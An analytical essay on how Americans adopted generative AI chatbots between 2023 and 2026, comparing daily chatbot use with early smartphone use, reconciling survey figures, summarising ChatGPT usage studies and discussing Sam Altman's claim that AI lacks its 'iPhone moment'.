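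More recent data on work also show wide reach but limited use. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) draws on four surveys conducted between August 2025 and May 2026. Respondents saw the ten most important tasks in their occupation and marked the ones they performed, then the ones for which they regularly used AI. More than 20 percent of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70 percent did in only one out of six. No single task passed 70 percent. Two people with the same job and the same tasks often differed in whether they used AI at all, so what AI can do only partly explains who uses it.

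Bick and colleagues suggest that people learn to use AI on a task where the benefit is obvious and then try it on others. Experienced users did use it for more tasks, but this is weak evidence on its own because enthusiasts probably both started earlier and experimented more. Better evidence is that factors that affected people's use at work, and were plausibly unrelated to their own enthusiasm, also predicted their use outside work. If people learn this way, their use should deepen with experience even without a new product, as the early-years version of the iPhone comparison predicts.

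## 2023 to 2026: from trying AI to using it every day

Bick and colleagues suggest that people learn AI by using it. If so, daily use should grow as the technology ages. More people have at least tried AI. In July 2023, 18 percent of American adults told Pew Research Center they had used ChatGPT, and by early 2025, 34 percent had. In February 2026, 44 percent said they used ChatGPT and 49 percent used a chatbot of some kind, according to Gottfried and colleagues.

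The February 2026 survey also asked how often people used chatbots. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) shows that 24 percent of the 5,119 adults used one daily: 4 percent almost constantly, 12 percent several times a day and 8 percent about once a day. Another 25 percent used chatbots less often, so American users divide almost evenly into daily and occasional ones.

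The table combines the survey's figures on reach with figures on daily use by age from Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026).

| Age | Use chatbots | Use them daily | Share of users who do so daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 31% | 47% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 34% | 56% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 19% | 45% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 7% | 30% |
| All adults | 49% | 24% | 49% |

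Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots at all, but people in their thirties and forties are at least as likely to use them daily. In 2024, men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to have used a chatbot. That gap had closed by 2026, but 27 percent of men used one daily, compared with 20 percent of women.

Many users are lukewarm about chatbots. Thirty-six percent of users enjoy using them a great deal or a fair amount, while 25 percent do not enjoy it much or at all. Some people evidently use chatbots daily because they are useful rather than fun.

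### People who do not use chatbots

Pew asked the 51 percent of adults who never use chatbots how much each of five possible reasons mattered. Sixty percent said lack of interest was a major reason, 54 percent said privacy was, 45 percent said distrust of the answers, and 29 percent said not knowing how to use a chatbot. Only 3 percent said worry that others would judge them was a major reason.

"Not interested" partly restates that someone does not use a product. It most resembles what Rogers called a lack of relative advantage, since these people think they already manage well enough without a chatbot. Not knowing how to use one is closer to his idea of complexity. Simpler products or a helpful relative could overcome that, but fewer than a third of non-users consider it a major obstacle. Some non-users may know too little about chatbots to judge them, since 30 percent of people aged 65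 and over had heard nothing about them.

About seven in ten non-users said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and 40 percent said they were not at all likely to. One in five said they were at least somewhat likely to. If all of them started and nobody stopped, the share of people using chatbots would rise from 49 percent to about 60 percent by early 2027.

People's expectations for the coming year are a poor guide to the coming decade, however. The share of Americans aged 65 and over with a smartphone nearly tripled between late 2014 and 2026. Smartphones improved and became harder to do without as banks, airlines and families came to expect everyone to have one. Chatbots would probably have to change in the same two ways before people who see no use for them now start using them.

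### Smartphones in 2011 and chatbots in 2026

Chatbots reached about the same level of daily use as smartphones did, but slightly sooner after launch. The smartphone figures come from Smith (2011), *35% of American adults own a smartphone*, and date from just under four years after the iPhone's launch. Pew's February 2026 survey took place a little over three years after ChatGPT's launch. The table's 2011 figures by age are estimates, calculated by multiplying the share of each age group that owned a smartphone by the share of those owners who went online with it on a typical day.

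| | Smartphones, May 2011 | Chatbots, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Years since the iPhone or ChatGPT | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Reach | 35% owned one | 49% used one |
| Daily share, all adults | 23% | 24% |
| Daily share, owners or users only | 68% | 49% |
| Daily share, ages 18–29 | about 42% | 31% |
| Daily share, ages 30–49 | about 32% | 34% |
| Daily share, ages 50 and over | about 8% | about 13% |

The two overall daily shares are within sampling error of each other. Many more people use chatbots than had a smartphone in 2011, but about half of chatbot users use them only now and then, whereas most smartphone owners went online with their phones every day. Daily smartphone use was also more concentrated among young people than daily chatbot use is.

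Price probably explains much of this, as it did with the home computer. The income figures fit that explanation. In 2011, adults in households earning $75,000 or more were nearly three times as likely to own a smartphone as those in households earning less than $30,000. In 2026, upper-income adults were 1.6 times as likely as lower-income adults to use a chatbot, though Pew defined the income groups differently.

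The 49 percent of chatbot users is a poor comparison with the 68 percent of smartphone owners because casual users lower the chatbot percentage. The share of all adults is a fairer comparison, since it doesn't depend on how many people tried the product out of curiosity, but it also has problems.

In 2011, Pew asked people who went online by phone whether they had done so "yesterday", but in 2026 it asked chatbot users how often they used one. The 2011 figure therefore includes some occasional users who had gone online the day before, while the 2026 figure leaves out everyone who used a chatbot only several times a week.

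As a rough correction, the 10 percent of adults who use chatbots several times a week would add 4 or 5 percentage points on a typical day, if they use them three or four days a week. The 15 percent who use them less often would add 2 points at most. Some people who say they use chatbots daily must also skip days, which would subtract perhaps 2 points. If adults had been asked the 2011 question, between 26 and 30 percent might have said that they used a chatbot yesterday. That would be between 53 and 61 percent of users, which is still below the smartphone figure but closer to it.

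The survey methods differed too. Pew interviewed people by telephone in 2011, but drew its 2026 respondents from a standing panel, and 96 percent of them answered online. People willing to take online surveys for years may be more comfortable with chatbots than other people, and Pew's weighting may not fully correct for that.

The 34 percent of smartphone owners in 2011 who had a BlackBerry, Palm or Windows phone also complicate the comparison, and chatbot adoption looks faster whether they are excluded or included. Excluding them reduces the daily share from 23 percent to about 15 percent, if they went online as often as other owners. Including them means measuring smartphone adoption from well before 2007.

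Most of these corrections favour chatbots, so their low daily use is weaker evidence that something is wrong. Benedict Evans has asked why so many people use chatbots weekly rather than daily, but the daily share for smartphones was no higher at a similar age. The comparison is less useful for predicting what happens next. About 34 percent of adults went online by smartphone on a typical day in spring 2012, so chatbots would need to reach that level by about September 2027 to keep pace.

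Daily chatbot use would probably have to grow differently from daily smartphone use, which rose between 2011 and 2012 mostly because more people bought a smartphone. Chatbots already reach half of adults, and most of the others say they aren't interested, so more of the growth would have to come from occasional users who develop a habit. A similar shift happened with the internet, but slowly. The share of American internet users who went online on a typical day rose from 60 percent in 2000 to 82 percent in 2012, according to Pew Research Center (2012), as broadband and smartphones made going online much easier. Even if every current occasional chatbot user became a daily one, daily use would still fall just short of half of adults.

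### Why surveys disagree about daily use

Another widely quoted figure suggests that daily use is much less common. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026), which gathers results from several surveys, puts adoption at 62 percent in May 2026. Nearly 90 percent of users report using generative AI every week, but only a quarter use it every day. Pew's figures imply that about half of users use it daily.

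Part of the difference comes from who counts as a user. The 62 percent matches the survey by Bick and colleagues, which covers people aged 18 to 64 and all generative AI, including tools inside other software. Pew's survey covers all adults but only chatbots. A broader definition brings in more occasional users, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. A quarter of 62 percent is about 16 percent of working-age adults, while Pew's figures imply that about 29 percent of adults under 65 use chatbots daily.

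The rest probably depends on how each survey defines "daily". Bick and colleagues count people as daily users only if they used AI every day of the previous week, or every workday for use at work. An earlier version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* reports that in late 2024, 39.6 percent of respondents used generative AI and 9.2 percent had used it every day. Those daily users were 23 percent of all users, close to the monitor's quarter. Pew offers the answer "about once a day", which also fits people who skip an occasional day.

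This difference in wording can have a large effect. Suppose that everyone who told Pew they used a chatbot daily did so on nine days out of ten, at random. The chance of using it on all seven days in a week would be 0.9 to the seventh power, or 48 percent. Under the strict count, 23 percent of users would then be daily users, even though nobody's behaviour had changed. The monitor and Pew could therefore both be right.

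Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* reports that 26 percent of Americans say they use AI daily and 50 percent at least weekly, which is close to Pew's result. Forrester's *The State Of GenAI And Consumers For 2026* reports that 24 percent of users worldwide use AI daily, which is closer to the monitor's result. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026) cites a February 2026 Gallup poll of 23,717 American employees, in which half used AI in their jobs and 13 percent, about a quarter of those users, did so daily.

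### User counts and time spent

Company figures don't depend on people's memories, but they rarely give the number of daily users. Harvard Business Review's *How People Are Really Using AI in 2026* (2026) reports 900 million regular users for ChatGPT and more than 750 million for Google's Gemini. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing company, dates ChatGPT's figure to February 2026 and describes it as a weekly count. Google has usually reported Gemini's monthly users, which gives a larger total than a weekly count would. Adding the two figures would also count many people twice.

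Nine hundred million people is about 11 percent of the world's population, but it is uncertain how many of them return every day. Epoch AI's figures for spring 2025 imply a ratio of daily to weekly users of about a third, if its total of 500 million users is a weekly count. Verasight's answers imply about half for Americans. Americans may use AI more often than other users, and daily use may have grown since spring 2025, but people may also overestimate how regularly they use it.

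Data on time spent are similarly mixed. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* reports that ChatGPT app users spent 17 minutes a day in the app in November 2025, up about 6 percent since March. By comparison, one group of early Android owners used their phones for about an hour a day in total. Seventeen minutes is substantial for a single app, but people who install the app are probably keener than those who only visit the website.

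ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled between November 2024 and November 2025, while visits to its website grew by about 50%. Website visits per weekly user therefore fell by about half. Epoch suggests that this may be because people moved to the app, which the traffic data leave out. People downloaded the app 1.9 billion times in the year to September 2025.

More of the growth in AI use at work has come from new users than from heavier use. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of employed adults who had used AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2 to 39.2 percent, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. The share of all work hours in which people used AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent. Dividing the second share by the first suggests that the average weekly user went from using AI in about 14.5 percent of working hours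 to about 16 percent. The share of adults using AI therefore grew by 39 percent, while the time each user spent with it grew by only about 11 percent. New users probably use AI less, though, so people who already used it in 2024 may have increased their use by more than 11 percent.

Figures for other countries mostly measure how many people use generative AI at all. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) presents Microsoft's estimates, which are based on anonymised activity on its own platforms and scaled up to each country's population aged 15 to 64. They count anyone who used a generative AI website or app in the second half of 2025. Countries with too little data are given a regional average, and the estimates for Russia, Iran and parts of China are especially uncertain. Microsoft's estimates are most likely the source of the ranking that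 put American adoption at 28.3 percent, about half of what American surveys find, so comparisons between countries need to use the same method for each country.

A 2025 survey by Future, which owns the technology site TechRadar, found that 40 percent of people in Britain and 34 percent in the United States used generative AI at least daily, according to TechRadar's *A third of people say they’re now using generative AI daily*. Both shares look high compared with Pew's figure of 24 percent a year later.

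### Evidence that use is falling

Future repeated its survey in 2026, with 1,008 respondents. TechRadar's *Has the AI novelty worn off?* reports that 14 percent used chatbots several times a day, down 31 percent from the earlier survey. The earlier figure must have been about 20 percent, because a fall of 31 percentage points would put it at 45 percent, above the share who used AI daily at all in 2025. The share who did not use chatbots rose by about a quarter, to 30 percent.

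The drop in heavy use is larger than sampling error would usually produce in surveys of this size, but the mix of respondents may have changed. People who read Future's publications were about twice as likely as others to use AI every day, so a survey that included fewer of them would show a decline even if nobody had cut back. Total daily use fell less, from 34 percent of Americans and 40 percent of Britons in 2025 to 31 percent of respondents in 2026.

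Two other sources hint at a plateau. Ipsos' *Generative AI use is getting more mainstream in America* describes frequent chatbot use as flat, although its headline and introduction suggest growth. The Stanford monitor notes a survey by Hartley and colleagues in which use at work has fallen, while surveys by Gallup and by Bick and colleagues show it still rising.

Most of the larger and longer-running surveys show AI use rising. Bick and colleagues found that the share of working-age adults who had used AI outside work in the past week rose in every quarter from late 2024 to spring 2026. Gallup's figure for daily use at work was its highest so far. The SSRS survey that found 65 percent of adults using AI weekly in May 2026 had found 52 percent in February, according to PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (2026). The data come from a panel based on random sampling, according to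 Edison Research's *Weekly Insights* (2026), but a rise of 13 points in three months is hard to believe when Bick and colleagues found a rise of only 3 points in weekly use outside work between the first and second quarters.

Weekly use is therefore almost certainly growing. There is less evidence on daily use outside work, because few surveys have included the same question about it for long enough to show a trend.

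### Who pays

Few Americans pay for a chatbot. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) tracked payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI using the credit and debit card records of 174 million American consumers, covering 114 billion transactions between January 2021 and April 2026. In April 2026, 2.9 percent of consumers paid for at least one of these companies' AI services, and 2.4 percent paid for OpenAI's. Nearly all subscribers had a basic plan costing $30 a month or less.

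The study leaves out free use and subscriptions that employers buy, so it does not measure how many people use AI. Even if everyone who personally pays one of these four companies used a chatbot daily, they would make up just over one in ten of Pew's daily users. The true share of subscribers may be somewhat higher, because a subscription bought through Apple's App Store usually appears on a card statement as a payment to Apple.

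Subscribers also leave quickly. Depending on the company, between 20 and 45 percent of customers were still subscribed a year later, a lower share than for many other subscription products. Many customers switched to a competitor rather than losing interest in AI. Egan and colleagues found that switching rose when companies released major new models, and that consumers increasingly treated the services as interchangeable. Others may have kept using AI through a free version that had become good enough.

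Smartphone owners in 2011 were less free to leave because many had signed two-year contracts, so their payments reflected those contracts as well as demand. The card records show that most people do not yet think the paid versions are worth the price, but the records are weak evidence of whether people have formed a habit.

### AI that people did not choose

Many people now use generative AI without opening a chatbot. Search engines place AI-written summaries above their results. Sixty percent of American adults told Pew they read these summaries, and another 10 percent weren't sure. Only 49 percent use chatbots, so at least 11 percent read the summaries but don't use chatbots. The Stanford monitor warns that surveys may miss this kind of use, along with the use of AI built into tools such as spelling checkers.

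Estimates of daily AI use depend heavily on what counts as AI. When Pew asked about AI more broadly in February 2026, 51 percent of adults thought they interacted with it at least once a day, more than twice the share who used chatbots daily. But 41 percent had already thought so in December 2022, when ChatGPT was two weeks old. Most of them must have had other kinds of AI in mind, such as voice assistants or the systems that recommend videos.

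There is a reasonable case for counting the summaries as AI use, because general-purpose technologies often enter daily life inside other products. A family that bought a refrigerator in 1940 was using an electric motor, even if no one in the house thought about motors. Similarly, a person who reads a summary instead of opening three websites is doing something differently because of AI.

AI search summaries fit poorly on an adoption curve, which is supposed to record people's decisions. The summaries appear because a search company put them there, and readers already had the habit of searching. The company could show them to most of the country, or remove them, within a week. Pew also asked only whether people *ever* read the summaries, and such questions have overstated daily use since the early web.

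It makes sense to count the summaries towards the reach of generative AI but keep them separate from daily chatbot use, because combining the two could greatly change the result. If half of the people who read summaries saw one on a typical day, between 30 and 54 percent of adults would use generative AI daily in either form, depending on how many of those people also used chatbots daily. At the higher figure, most American adults would be using generative AI every day, including many who have told Pew that they are not interested in using it.

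## 2023 to 2026: what people use AI for

Figures on daily chatbot use count all uses together, from homework to recipes. Researchers can separate the uses by surveying people, which can cover every chatbot, or by analysing the messages people type, which record exactly how they use one company's product.

### A million conversations with ChatGPT

Economists at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard took the second approach in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). They sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million randomly selected conversations from between May 2024 and June 2025. Software removed personal details, and a language model sorted each message by topic and purpose, using up to ten earlier messages as context. No researcher read the messages. The economists also tested the sorting on a public collection of chatbot conversations, where the model's choices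 correlated highly with people's.

The sample leaves out people who said they were under 18, people who weren't logged in, and people who had refused to share messages for training. It also leaves out the plans that companies and universities buy. As a result, it misses much use at work and nearly all use by school pupils. Because the economists took one message per conversation, a tutoring session of thirty messages counted the same as a single question.

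The share of messages related to paid work fell from 47 percent in June 2024 to 27 percent a year later. Work messages more than tripled over that year, from 213 million a day to 716 million, but non-work messages grew eightfold, from 238 million a day to 1.9 billion. Most of the shift came from existing users changing what they asked, rather than from new users with different interests.

OpenAI has since extended the data to September 2026, with a million messages for each month, and describes what the data cover in *Signals individual data* (2026). Most of the later figures below come from Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026), and the figure for information comes from Southern's *ChatGPT Data* (2026).

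| Share of consumer ChatGPT messages | Original study, mid-2024 | Original study, mid-2025 | Later series, July 2024 | Later series, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% | 26% | 28% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% | 34% | 21% |
| Information | 14% | 24% | – | about 20% |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% | 14% | 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | 7% | 2% | 9% |
| Related to work (any topic) | 47% | 27% | 52% | 32% |

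Practical guidance means advice fitted to the person, such as tutoring or a runner's training plan, while information means facts that are the same for everyone, such as the Boston Marathon's qualifying times. In about two thirds of writing requests, users ask ChatGPT to edit, translate or summarise text they supply.

The two series use the same sorting instructions, but work's share in mid-2024 is about five percentage points higher in the later one. Its 32 percent for September 2026 is therefore poor evidence that work's share has recovered since 2025. Writing and technical help both lost share in the year to July 2025, but total messages grew more than fivefold, so requests for writing more than tripled and requests for technical help roughly doubled.

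Image requests jumped in April 2025, when ChatGPT gained new image tools. They rose again after another new version in April 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). People evidently take up some uses when the product improves, as the pre-iPhone view predicts.

### What people say they use chatbots for

In the February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues, about four in ten American adults said they used chatbots to search for information, and 38 percent of employed adults used them for tasks at work. A quarter or fewer used them for fun, for making or editing images and videos, for medical advice, or for diet and fitness. Thirteen percent got news from them. One in ten used them for emotional support, and fewer for companionship.

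Searching for information is common among chatbot users of every age. About half of all adults under 50 use a chatbot for this, compared with 37 percent of those aged 50 to 64 and 20 percent of those 65 and over. But among chatbot users alone, the share is higher for those over 50, at nearly 90 percent, than for younger users, at about 80 percent.

The survey counts people and the ChatGPT data counts messages, so they give different impressions. About four in five chatbot users look things up, but only a fifth of messages are for that purpose. About one user in five has sought emotional support, but relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9 percent of messages in the original study.

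Where emotional support ranks among uses of AI can depend heavily on the method. Chatterji and colleagues contrast their figure with a 2025 ranking by Marc Zao-Sanders that put therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI. Zao-Sanders collected examples from online forums and articles, where people probably write more about a chatbot that consoled them than about one that shortened an email. Still, one in five adults under 30 told Pew that they had turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice.

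### What people do less of

To learn what chatbots replace, researchers need to see what people do outside them. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) used browsing records from the research firm Comscore, which tracked home computers in more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. By the end of 2024, 16 percent of households had visited ChatGPT at least once. The records don't include phones, so the true share was higher.

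Blank and colleagues estimated how ChatGPT changed households' browsing between 2022 and 2024. Simply comparing users with non-users could mislead, because someone who loses a job may start using ChatGPT and also change their browsing for other reasons. The economists therefore looked at what each household did online in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Households that spent more time on sites offering much of what ChatGPT would later do, such as Wikipedia and the study aid Quizlet, went on to adopt ChatGPT at a higher rate. The economists based their estimate on that difference.

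Blank and colleagues estimate that adopting ChatGPT reduced search engines' share of a household's browsing time by 18 percentage points and news sites' share by 4 points, and raised the share spent on games by 10 points. Time on leisure sites grew by a factor of about 4.5, while time on practical sites, such as learning or shopping sites, did not clearly change. They conclude that ChatGPT roughly doubled people's efficiency at practical online tasks and left them more time for leisure.

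The size of these effects is hard to believe. In late 2024, ChatGPT took up 0.4 percent of browsing time across all households, and perhaps 2.5 percent in households that had ever used it, which is very little for a tool that is said to have more than quadrupled leisure browsing.

The method also magnifies small differences. Households one standard deviation higher on the 2021 measure were only about 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT, and their leisure browsing grew by about 4 percent more. The factor of 4.5 comes from attributing all of that 4 percent to the few additional ChatGPT users. If anything else changed these households' browsing after 2022, the method would multiply its effect about forty times. The estimate for practical sites is so imprecise that time on them could have more than halved or more than doubled.

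Other researchers have also found a decline in searching, which makes the finding more credible. *ChatGPT Access Tied To 9% Drop In Traditional Search* (Southern, 2026) describes a study that linked wider access to ChatGPT's own web search with a 9 percent fall in traditional searches. Blank and colleagues cite work by Padilla and others in which people who started using AI made fewer searches for information but just as many to reach a particular website.

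People also use search engines and chatbots together. In the half hour around a visit to ChatGPT, Google's share of people's browsing time was 16 percentage points higher than it was for similar people who never used ChatGPT. Course websites, the design tool Canva and the job site Indeed were also unusually common, while YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia were unusually rare. About 80 percent of browsing in these half hours was on practical sites, so people seem to use ChatGPT mainly to get something done.

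### Students, programmers and other workers

Students are among the heaviest users. Requests for tutoring or teaching made up 10 percent of all messages in the original ChatGPT study, and people aged 18 to 25 sent about 46 percent of messages from adults who gave their age. Only 23 percent of the messages from this age group were related to work. In the browsing records, the site whose visits rose most above their usual level around the time people used ChatGPT, after Google, belonged to Instructure, which makes software for running school and university courses.

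According to Rijo, the share of ChatGPT messages sent by people aged 18 to 24 fell from 39 percent in July 2024 to 31 percent in September 2026. Students' use may also be less settled than it looks, because the essays stop when a course ends. These figures don't measure whether students keep using ChatGPT in their first jobs.

Programming accounted for only 4.2 percent of ChatGPT messages in the original study. Chatterji and colleagues compare this with research on Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, in which programming made up 33 percent of work-related conversations. They suggest that the two products attract different people, and that many programmers have moved from ChatGPT to specialised tools. OpenAI's later series leaves out Codex, its coding agent, so it also understates how much programmers use AI. But programming is an everyday use only for people who write software, and they are a small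 share of adults.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work* (2026) reports that just over a quarter of American workers use ChatGPT for their jobs, compared with 45 percent of those with postgraduate degrees. But people in very different jobs ask for similar things. Chatterji and colleagues found that getting information and making decisions were among the five most common work activities in nearly every occupation. Rijo's *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (2026) reports that decisions accounted for 21.6 percent of American work requests in the later data.

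Some workers also use ChatGPT for tasks that usually belong to another occupation, as when a salesperson analyses data that once went to an analyst. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026), which draws on more than 800,000 messages from American users, finds that such tasks accounted for 16.8 percent of work messages and 43.5 percent of messages about occupation-specific tasks. These figures imply that about three fifths of work messages concerned tasks common to many jobs.

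Occupation seems to affect how much people use AI mainly because it determines how much of their day they spend reading, writing and making decisions at a screen. A lawyer could use a chatbot dozens of times a week, while a bus driver may have almost no occasion to use one until after work.

Much less is known about personal agents, meaning AI that carries out errands such as booking a table or paying a bill. None of the 24 categories in the ChatGPT study covers such errands. The closest evidence is about shopping. The article *6.9% Of ChatGPT Conversations Showed Purchase Intent In U.S. Panel* (Southern, 2026) reports on an American panel in which about one conversation in fourteen showed an intention to buy something, though this does not mean ChatGPT made the purchase.

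### Which uses replaced a habit

Like phone uses, AI uses differ in how closely they follow earlier habits. Some *replace a habit*, such as searching the web for a fact or writing a first draft oneself. Others *improve on a habit*. People have long turned to friends, teachers and books for advice, but a chatbot is available at any hour and answers follow-up questions. A few were *impossible before* for most people, such as getting a picture from a written description or making a working program without knowing how to code.

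| Use | Kind | Share of ChatGPT messages | Americans who ever use a chatbot for it (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up information | Replaces a habit | about 20% (2026) | about 40% of adults |
| Writing and editing | Replaces a habit | 21% (2026) | – |
| News | Replaces a habit | – | 13% of adults |
| Tutoring and other advice | Improves on a habit | 28% (2026) | – |
| Emotional support | Improves on a habit | 1.9% (2024–25) | 10% of adults |
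| Images and other media | Mostly impossible before | 9% (2026) | a quarter of adults or fewer |

The boundaries between categories are rough. Editing a user's own e-mail could count as improving a habit or replacing one, and the media category includes questions about existing photographs. Even so, uses that were impossible before make up a small part of the total. Most people use chatbots for things they already did in some other way, as the first iPhone owners used their phones for the web and music.

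None of these is a universal everyday use yet, because only about a quarter of American adults use a chatbot daily for any purpose. The 38 percent who use one for work tasks are a share of employed adults, who make up about 60 percent of all adults. That means only about 23 percent of all adults use a chatbot for work, many of them less than daily.

Looking up information comes closest to being an everyday use. It is the most common use in Pew's survey and the only one that most users in every age group report, and it doesn't depend on having a particular job. Chatbot users probably also do it regularly, though Pew asked only whether they ever do it. In July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. If a fifth to a quarter of those were requests for information, the average user made five or six a week. Heavy users raise that average, so a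 typical user made fewer.

People already know how to type a question into a box, so they can easily switch to a chatbot for information or stay with a search engine, which answers many simple questions just as well. Retired people also have less need for the other common uses, since they rarely have essays or reports to write. Work accounted for only 16 percent of the ChatGPT messages of people aged 66 and over. Older people are also less confident in using chatbots, with 6 percent of adults 65 and over telling Pew they were extremely or very confident, compared with about three in ten adults under 30.

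### How a chat box can be popular without a shared use

A chat box accepts almost any request, so two people can both rely on it without using it for any of the same things. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 100 adults use a chatbot with ten possible uses. Each of the 50 uses it for four things, spread evenly so that each use has 20 users. Each user needs the chatbot for each of their four uses on one day in five, at random.

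On a typical day, only four of the 100 adults use the chatbot for any one purpose, such as finding a recipe or getting help with a letter. But each user opens it whenever at least one of their four needs comes up, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent. About 30 of the 100 adults therefore use the chatbot on a typical day.

Real uses are less evenly spread, but people seem to find more of them over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50 percent more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The task count can only rise, because it includes every kind of task a person has ever tried, so the growth in messages is better evidence that people find more reasons to come back.

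Some uses matter to many people but make up a tiny share of all messages. Nearly 2 million ChatGPT messages a week concern health insurance, according to Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*, or about one in every 9,000 of the messages people were sending by mid-2025.

Early internet users kept coming back for e-mail, and smartphone owners for texts, because other people wrote to them. A chatbot can help write a message, but its users don't hear from their friends through it. They open it when they have a question or a task, which isn't every day.

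Whether chatbots have a shared use also depends on how broadly a use is defined. Chatterji and colleagues sorted messages by purpose as well as by topic, and classed 49 percent as asking for information or advice, 40 percent as asking for a piece of work, and 11 percent as expressing a view or feeling. Nearly all chatbot users probably ask questions, but that category includes both looking up a marathon's qualifying times and seeking advice about a divorce, so like "going online", it is too broad to count as a single use.

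## The dispute over whether AI still lacks its iPhone

In May 2025 Evans estimated that between 5 and 15 percent of people had a use for a chatbot every day, while at least twice as many knew how to use one but found a reason to only about once a week. He wondered whether this was just a matter of time, and weekly users would become daily ones as the models matured and people formed new habits. Or the problem might be the product, with AI at the point smartphones had reached before the iPhone, when everyone could see the promise but something was still missing.

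Evans left the question open. He distrusted weekly counts because social media companies had boasted of monthly users who plainly got little from the product. Daily use is a fair test for a social network, whose users come back because their friends keep posting. A maps app would fail it, because few smartphone owners need directions every day. Asking a chatbot a question once a week may be more like looking up a route than opening WhatsApp.

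Daily use has also grown since Evans wrote. Pew found that 24 percent of American adults used a chatbot daily in February 2026, well above the top of his range, and about half of chatbot users now use one every day. His question still applies to the other half and to adults who never use one.

### The case for waiting

Daily chatbot use is about as common as daily smartphone use was when smartphones were similarly new, and OpenAI's records show that people send more messages in the months after they sign up. Both suggest that habits are forming at a normal pace. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, mostly argues that a product is missing, but he has also given some of the best examples of people who simply haven't changed their habits yet.

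In August 2026 Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he had expected GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to upend the software business quickly, but people kept buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. "The economy just has so much inertia," he said, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Admits It’s Going to Take a Long Time*. He compared these software customers to the people who kept visiting Blockbuster's video shops after Netflix began sending DVDs by post. That change took twelve years, from Netflix's start in 1998 to Blockbuster's bankruptcy in 2010. But Netflix added streaming in 2007, and some of Blockbuster's customers presumably left for the better product.

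TNW's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* reports that Altman has used computers the same way for 20 years. He believes Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work, gives him a better way to do things, but he still pastes text between messaging apps and scrolls through his inbox looking for the least painful message to open. Few people have better access to AI or a stronger reason to use it, so it is not surprising that most office workers have changed little in three years. His example is less encouraging about the next three years, because he gave no sign that his old habits were fading.

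### Altman's case for a missing product

Altman says AI has not changed his habits and calls this "mostly a product failure". He had a Palm Treo in about 2003 and remembers that most of what the iPhone needed already existed. 字母榜's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, adds that he thought the Treo lacked one or two ways of interacting, such as multi-touch, and above all the idea that made the iPhone what it was. He believes AI is now at the same stage, with all the technical pieces in place but no product that completely changes how people use computers.

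The history of phones supports him only in part. Carriers had to supply flat-rate data and faster networks before most people browsed the web on a phone, and a better product idea would not have given Treo owners either one. AI may also lack things it needs from outside the product. Altman told Senra that his biggest limit now is how little the AI knows about him. He would like an agent that reads the internal messages and customer stories he has no time for and advises him on big decisions. A company that wants such an agent has to open its records to it, and a family would have to trust an AI company with its private messages. Many Americans who never use chatbots cite privacy as a major reason. Good design may ease that worry, but it can't by itself supply the trust and access the agent needs.

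Altman's view that a missing product is the main obstacle is also somewhat at odds with how he runs OpenAI. He spends most of his effort on research and computing capacity, and believes that everything else will follow if OpenAI makes smarter models and runs them efficiently for many people. OpenAI closed Sora, its video product, because it used too much computing power, and closed its Atlas browser because it needed the staff elsewhere, although Altman still considers Atlas the best browser there was. Someone who held his view might have kept more experiments going. Altman would reply that he closed them to concentrate on something better, and OpenAI has since merged ChatGPT with Codex.

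The missing-product view is also hard to disprove. People can blame a missing product for any level of use short of universal, and can identify an iPhone moment with confidence only years later. Jensen Huang announced in March 2023 that the moment had come. More than three years later, Altman, who heads the company whose product Huang had in mind, thinks it hasn't. Altman also has something to sell, since OpenAI is developing its own devices.

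### Uses that other companies build

Altman wants OpenAI to be more of a platform company than a product company, with one interface for everybody and one connection that lets other businesses build on its models. That would fit the prediction in O'Reilly's *Where Are the “Killer Apps” of AI?* (2026) that the decisive uses will come from companies that build on top of AI.

In 1993 O'Reilly's company showed one of the first commercial websites at a trade show. Visitors could hardly believe that a click brought up a picture from a computer thousands of miles away, and many people decided that the web browser was the killer app. Microsoft and Netscape then fought over who would own it. Microsoft won, but the victory mattered much less than anyone had expected, because the indispensable products were Amazon, Google and other sites. O'Reilly remembers a friend who bought her first computer to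 shop on Amazon, as people had once bought an Apple II to run VisiCalc. He regards ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as the browsers of this era, and coding agents as its plumbing, which must be in place before anyone can build the rest.

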